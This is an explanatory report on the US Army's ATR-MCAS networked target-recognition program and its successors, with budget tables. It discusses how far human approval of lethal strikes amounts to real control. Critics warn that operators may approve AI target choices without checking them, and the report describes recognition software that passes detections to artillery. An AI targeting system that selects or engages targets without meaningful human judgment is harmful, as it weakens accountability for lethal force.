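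There is little evidence for the claim that ATR-MCAS was not limited to specific uses. The exercises tested reconnaissance and the move from reconnaissance to attack. In some 2020 engagements, operators also sent a drone to confirm what Prometheus had found, which resembles the verification mission. The published accounts do not describe a test of the screening mission or of long surveillance from a fixed position. The exercises they describe took place in the American Southwest, so they do not show how the software would perform in snow or dense forest.

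### Human control

The Army's position was that a person would approve any use of lethal force. AFCEA reported that at Yuma a person approved each target and then confirmed the release of the weapon the software had chosen. Coffman told Freedberg that removing the person was probably feasible but that the Army would not do it. Murray and Hagner write that it is "Army policy" for a person to make the decision, but they also expect future war to occur "at machine speed". The Army's wording was not always consistent. For example, its article on the 2020 exercise advertised artificial intelligence that "can autonomously engage a target".

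People approved the shots in the engagements that reporters described in detail, so the exercises support the claim in its narrow sense. Critics dispute how much such an approval is worth, and witnesses argued the point on 16 September 2026 at a Washington hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives. The commission's notice for the hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), covers decision support systems and autonomous targeting tools in general. The hearing concerned other systems, and the notice does not mention ATR-MCAS.

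*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) quotes Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, as saying that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." Mysyshyn argued that the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the software's recommendation, especially when supervising several systems at once. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA warned that a faster process makes it hard to establish whether anyone exercised real judgment before a strike. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, said that small changes in the input to statistical AI can produce very different outputs, which is much the same weakness Coffman described as "brittle."

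This objection applies to the Yuma design. If the whole chain takes 20 seconds, a person has only part of that time to judge the target and the choice of weapon. Short reports also give that person less to check. Coffman answered that someone always looks at the sensor image before deciding to fire. Matty answered that a person in the loop is "not a huge time sink" when the software presents the right information. But people who approve everything without checking would also be fast. The Army could test whether operators check the targets by planting false ones in an exercise and counting how many they reject, but it does not appear to have published such a test.

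Current Pentagon policy, set out in a 2023 directive, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which leaves room for disagreement about how long a person needs and how much they must see. A bipartisan House bill introduced in July 2026 would go further by requiring commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Verification by a second robot running its own recognition software, as in the 2021 exercise, presumably would not meet that requirement, though a soldier studying raw video might.

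## What later Army programs took up

The Army continued to fund the idea behind ATR-MCAS under other names until at least 2026. The closest continuation is a pair of research projects, CL6 and CL7, both titled "ATR Using Multiple Cooperative Sensors". Several other Army efforts do some of the same work, though no public document links them to ATR-MCAS.

| Effort | Where the sensors are | Shares reports over a network | Moves by itself | Purpose | Link to ATR-MCAS |
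|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CL6 and CL7 | Teams of air and ground vehicles | Yes | Yes | Reconnaissance | Very likely a continuation |
| ATLAS, a gunner's aid | One gunner's sight | Not described | No | Faster firing | None documented |
| Smart Search | Small drones | Yes | Yes | Scouting for a squad | None documented |
| Ground-based Multi-Mission Payload | A military vehicle and ground robots | Yes | Not described | Finding explosives | None documented |
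| Ivy Sting 2, a division's exercise | Not described | Yes | Not described | Artillery fire | None documented |
| BAE Systems' recognition software | Crewed armored vehicles | Hoped for | No | Spotting ground threats | None documented |

### Projects CL6 and CL7

The US defense budget groups related research projects into numbered lines called program elements. CL7 is in element 0602180A, which funds applied research, roughly meaning tests of whether a method could work. CL6 is in element 0603040A, which funds advanced technology, roughly meaning building a method into prototypes for field experiments.

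According to HigherGov's summary of the fiscal 2024 budget, CL7 was to develop algorithms for a team of air and ground sensors that navigate by themselves and share what they detect. The team would find, identify, locate and track targets during reconnaissance. The Army described ATR-MCAS in nearly the same terms in 2020. Tracking would fill a gap in the NREC robots' software, which treated every object as stationary.

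The sensors were to cover the "optical, thermal, and electromagnetic spectrums". Light and heat radiation are also electromagnetic, so "electromagnetic" here presumably refers to radio and radar signals. A sensor could detect a vehicle by its radio transmissions even when trees hide it from every camera.

By fiscal 2026, HigherGov's summary listed some narrower goals. One was "multi-scale detection", which in computer vision means recognizing an object whether it fills the picture or covers only a few pixels. Another was to fuse data across platforms, so that a truck seen by both a drone and a ground robot appears only once on the map. Guttendorf and colleagues had not described this step for the NREC robots. The project was also developing an interface for soldiers to assign tasks to the sensors and receive reports. These goals are consistent with a team fixing weaknesses in an earlier system,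 but anyone building robots of this kind would run into the same problems.

CL6 and CL7 very likely continue ATR-MCAS, but no document naming it as their predecessor has been found to confirm this. Their aims are similar, and the 2024 summary shortens "multiple cooperative autonomous sensors" to MCAS, the abbreviation ATR-MCAS used for nearly the same words. The AI Integration Center (AI2C), which carried on the AI Task Force's work, managed the applied research element and also coordinated the other element, according to HigherGov's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Advanced Technologies*. Alongside CL7, the applied element funded work on intelligence support, predictive maintenance and talent management. Together with threat recognition, these were the four applications the task force had picked for its early results.

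The Army was also paying for more basic work on the problem. HigherGov's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Basic Research* lists target detection with "Multiple Cooperative Autonomous Sensors" among the aims of a third element in fiscal 2024. Four years after the team collected its first images, the Army was still funding the idea at every stage from basic science to prototypes.

### The money

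The table gives the two elements' totals in millions of dollars. The figures for 2025 onward come from the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), the Pentagon's official list of research spending. The earlier figures come from HigherGov.

| Fiscal year | Applied research (includes CL7) | Advanced technology (includes CL6) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 14.5 | 0.9 |
| 2023 | 15.5 | 6.4 (enacted) |
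| 2024 | 23.7 | 13.2 (requested) |
| 2025 | 17.1 | 25.0 |
| 2026 (enacted) | 13.7 | 37.5 |
| 2027 (requested) | none | none |

For 2025, Congress had enacted $20.3 million for the applied element, about $3 million more than the amount later recorded.

None of these sums is the budget of CL6 or CL7. HigherGov's 2026 summary describes nine projects in the applied element alone, including one on countering enemy AI and one on logistics. An even split of that year's money would give each project about $1.5 million, which shows the rough scale but is not an estimate of CL7's share. Neither HigherGov nor the R-1 lists funding for individual projects. Those figures should be in the Army's budget justification books.

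The totals show a shift toward prototypes. In its 2024 budget, the Army forecast that in 2026 it would spend $22.2 million on the applied element and $14.1 million on the advanced one. Congress enacted $13.7 million and $37.5 million, respectively. The extra money may have gone to other projects in the advanced element, so the totals don't establish that cooperative sensing had moved from the laboratory into field trials.

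The Army requested no money for either element, or for the basic AI research element, in fiscal 2027. The R-1 published in April 2026 leaves all three lines blank, and the remaining applied research lines add up exactly to the Army's stated total of $914 million, so the blanks are not a printing error. The three elements together received $68.2 million in 2026.

The R-1 does not explain the blanks. The Army may have ended the work, since its request for applied research as a whole was 40% below the 2026 level. It may instead have moved the projects to other elements. HigherGov's *All Domain Convergence Advanced Technology* describes an element that also uses AI to improve threat recognition, but the Army requested only $3.6 million for it in 2027, far too little to absorb all the projects from the blank elements. If CL7 moved, it more likely went to the applied research line Lethality Technology,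 because CL7 supported the Army's "lethality portfolio" and that line grew by $56 million while most others shrank. This is a guess from the totals, since the R-1 does not list the projects inside each line. Congress can also add money that the Army did not request.

### The AI Integration Center

While it still had funding, the center kept seeking help with the problems that ATR-MCAS had faced. U.S. Army Futures Command's *Broad Agency Announcement for Basic, Applied, and Advanced Scientific Research* (2024), an open call for proposals to the center, requests land and air platforms that can "collaborate to accomplish complex goals autonomously". It also requests ways to detect small or hidden targets, run machine learning on small, rugged computers, explain how uncertain a result is, and learn from very few examples. The last of these would help with the brittleness that Coffman described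 at Yuma.

In March 2024 the center's staff also joined soldiers of the 6th Squadron, 8th Cavalry Regiment in Germany for drone test flights and software troubleshooting, according to a photo caption in the U.S. Army's *Army establishes new AI, machine learning career path for officers* (2025). The caption does not describe the software, though a cavalry squadron would be an obvious unit to try out a descendant of ATR-MCAS because it does reconnaissance.

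By August 2025 Army leaders were describing education as part of the center's role. Joseph Welch, then a deputy to the head of Army Futures Command, told FedTech (2025) that the center and the Army Software Factory would spread a general understanding of AI through the service, eventually down to rifle squads.

Soon afterwards the Army folded Futures Command into a new Transformation and Training Command, under which it activated a Futures and Concepts Command on 12 February 2026 (Smith, 2026, *U.S. Army Futures and Concepts Command Activates*). The Army says the new organization has more than 25,000 people, and it took over the C5ISR Center's parent command. It is unclear where the AI Integration Center ended up. The center's call for proposals runs until May 2029, but an open call allows the Army to make awards without guaranteeing that it has money for them. The center's research elements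 are blank for 2027, so its future as a sponsor of cooperative sensing is in doubt.

### The C5ISR Center's recognition work

The C5ISR Center's AiTR work is older than ATR-MCAS and has a different origin. According to the U.S. Army, the center used recognition software in Iraq and Afghanistan mainly to find roadside bombs, in combination with ground-penetrating radar. This radar sends radio waves into the soil and records the echoes from what is below the surface. The software picked out echoes that might come from a bomb. That is also aided recognition, but it has little in common with spotting a tank across a valley.

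The center later worked on a gunner's aid called the Advanced Targeting and Lethality Aided System (ATLAS). *Army researchers, Soldiers test new sensor capabilities* (Snyder, 2021) describes how it works. The software searches the scene while the gunner does. When it detects a possible target, it sends the gunner a picture. If the gunner selects the picture, the sight swings to that spot for a closer look.

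Soldiers who tried a virtual prototype found that after the sight moved, they easily lost track of where they had been searching. The center's engineers added a function that returns the view to its earlier position, and soldiers from the 3rd Infantry Division tested it at Fort Belvoir, Virginia, in 2021. Snyder gives no figures for how often soldiers lost their place or how much the fix helped.

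ATLAS is meant to help one gunner fire sooner, and it shares little with ATR-MCAS beyond recognition software and a person who judges the result. The finding is still relevant to the claim that ATR-MCAS would reduce cognitive load. The aid took over some of the searching but gave the soldier the new task of working out where to resume. A soldier who opened a drone's video from an ATR-MCAS alert and then went back to watching a different hillside could have the same trouble.

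The C5ISR Center also has a way to measure such effects. Its psychologists score soldiers' performance and then interview them. They do much of the testing indoors with recorded images, because in the field a passing cloud can make the task harder for one soldier than for the next. But John Graybeal, the lead psychologist, said his team limits the number of images so that fatigue does not lower the scores. The tests therefore cannot measure how much an aid helps soldiers who have been watching a screen for hours, and helping such soldiers was a large part of the case for ATR-MCAS.

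The center's work on small drones is the closest of its projects in function to ATR-MCAS. The software includes Smart Search, which lets a drone search an area by itself, detect targets and follow the important ones. Soldiers from the 1st Armored Division tried it in 2025 at Fort Irwin, California, during Project Convergence Capstone 5, a later exercise in the series that began at Yuma. Lafontaine quotes program leader Mathew Wilson as saying that the drone launched, flew to the area, searched it and sent back targets "without any further human interaction". Detections appeared on a shared map in the same family of Android software that the NREC robots used. Squad leader Sgt. Brian Ward called the system "a game changer", but the Army published no detection or false-alarm rates.

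The drone research in Wilson's account overlaps with ATR-MCAS in sensing, networking, autonomy and purpose. But it began before ATR-MCAS collected its first images, and the map software is common across the military, so the two look like parallel responses to the same need. The biggest difference is that Wilson's account describes a drone searching alone, with no ground robot to check its findings.

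Wilson also said that AiTR "has not yet been fielded", presumably referring to small drones, given what the center had already used in Iraq and Afghanistan. If so, squads still lacked this kind of help in August 2025, more than five years after Lowrance promised soldiers a "teammate".

The center's latest version, the Ground-based Multi-Mission Payload, returns to detecting explosives. *Army researchers modernize breaching for ground platforms through AI-enabled explosive hazard detection* (Lafontaine, 2026) describes it as a package of sensors and software that engineers have mounted on a military vehicle, a robot dog and an eight-wheeled unmanned carrier. It detects and classifies explosive hazards and maps them for people in the vehicles and the command post. As in ATR-MCAS's mixed teams, the ground sensors are meant to detect threats that drones cannot.

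Like ATR-MCAS, the payload is supposed to accept new components easily. The Army owns the payload's software architecture and can add recognition algorithms from any supplier, whereas ATR-MCAS was to rely on data mediation. In April 2026 the payload was still a proof of concept, which the center demonstrated at Fort Belvoir. The team planned trials in other climates and listed snow, dust, foliage and different soils among the conditions the payload must handle.

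### Recognition software in Army units

Meanwhile, Army divisions had begun to try recognition software. The 4th Infantry Division used it in November 2025 in Ivy Sting 2, part of a series of exercises with a prototype of Next Generation Command and Control, a program that uses commercial technology to carry information among headquarters, sensors and weapons. The U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* lists its aims for AI as faster fires and a lower "cognitive burden on Soldiers". The second aim closely resembles Lowrance's description of ATR-MCAS.

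Before the shooting, the division spent a week training its models on "hulks", the derelict vehicles soldiers use as range targets. Maj. Gen. Patrick Ellis told reporters, in Breaking Defense's *‘That’s a tank’*, that the software then recognized a hulk as a tank and that the detection led to an artillery mission. Ellis said the software passes some cases to a person to decide, and that a person also reviews its high-confidence detections. He expected the software to make the division faster but did not say by how much.

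The ATR-MCAS team also spent about a week collecting images in January 2020, but by Ivy Sting 2 a unit could use the result sooner. The test was easy, however. The software had to identify only one kind of target, and Ellis said the next step was to add more so that it would have to tell them apart. The hulks also stay in place, so the model may have learned their backgrounds too, the weakness that Shaya measured. Unlike the hulks, a working tank has a hot engine and a crew trying to hide it. Ivy Sting 2 shows that a detection can travel through the command network to the guns, but it is poor evidence that the software would find an enemy's tanks.

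No public source traces the division's software to ATR-MCAS. Ellis credited "some pretty powerful AI companies" with helping to train the models. The nearest connection is Welch, who was leading the Army's command and control program by then and had promoted the AI Integration Center a few months earlier. This links the offices but does not show that any code or data passed between the projects.

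The program is also much larger than the center's research. The Army requested $3.8 billion for it in fiscal 2027, up from $3 billion, according to ExecutiveGov. Ceder (2026), in *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*, reported $93.6 million in awards that October for applications alone, more than the three AI research elements had received in 2026. If networked recognition reaches large numbers of soldiers, it may well come as a feature of this commercial software.

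BAE Systems, a defense company, hopes its recognition software will become part of the program. In December 2025 it announced plans to test the software at Army exercises starting in January 2026, on the Bradley fighting vehicle and a newer armored carrier, the AMPV. The company trains its model on images from a military simulator, according to Breaking Defense's *BAE to debut AI-powered target recognition on Bradley, AMPVs* (2025). A simulator can show a vehicle from any angle and in any weather, and because it records where each object is, nobody has to draw the boxes by hand. However, the model may learn details specific to simulated tanks and do worse on real ones.

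Don Widener, a technology chief at BAE, which makes the product, said that soldiers with this kind of help always beat soldiers without it in recognition tests, but he gave no scores. He also said BAE's "horizontal view" from the ground was unusual because the military had spent a decade training its software on pictures from above. Four months earlier, Wilson had told Lafontaine nearly the opposite, that Pentagon research on AiTR had focused on ground platforms and small drones were the new part. Each man may be right about the projects he knows best. ATR-MCAS had set out to combine both views in 2020, and the Origin robots at Yuma had already recognized a T-72 from the ground.

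Like ATR-MCAS, BAE's software performs the recognition step, and the company hopes to network it as well. The software runs on crewed vehicles, not on robots sent ahead of the soldiers. The Army had not put it on contract when BAE announced the trials.
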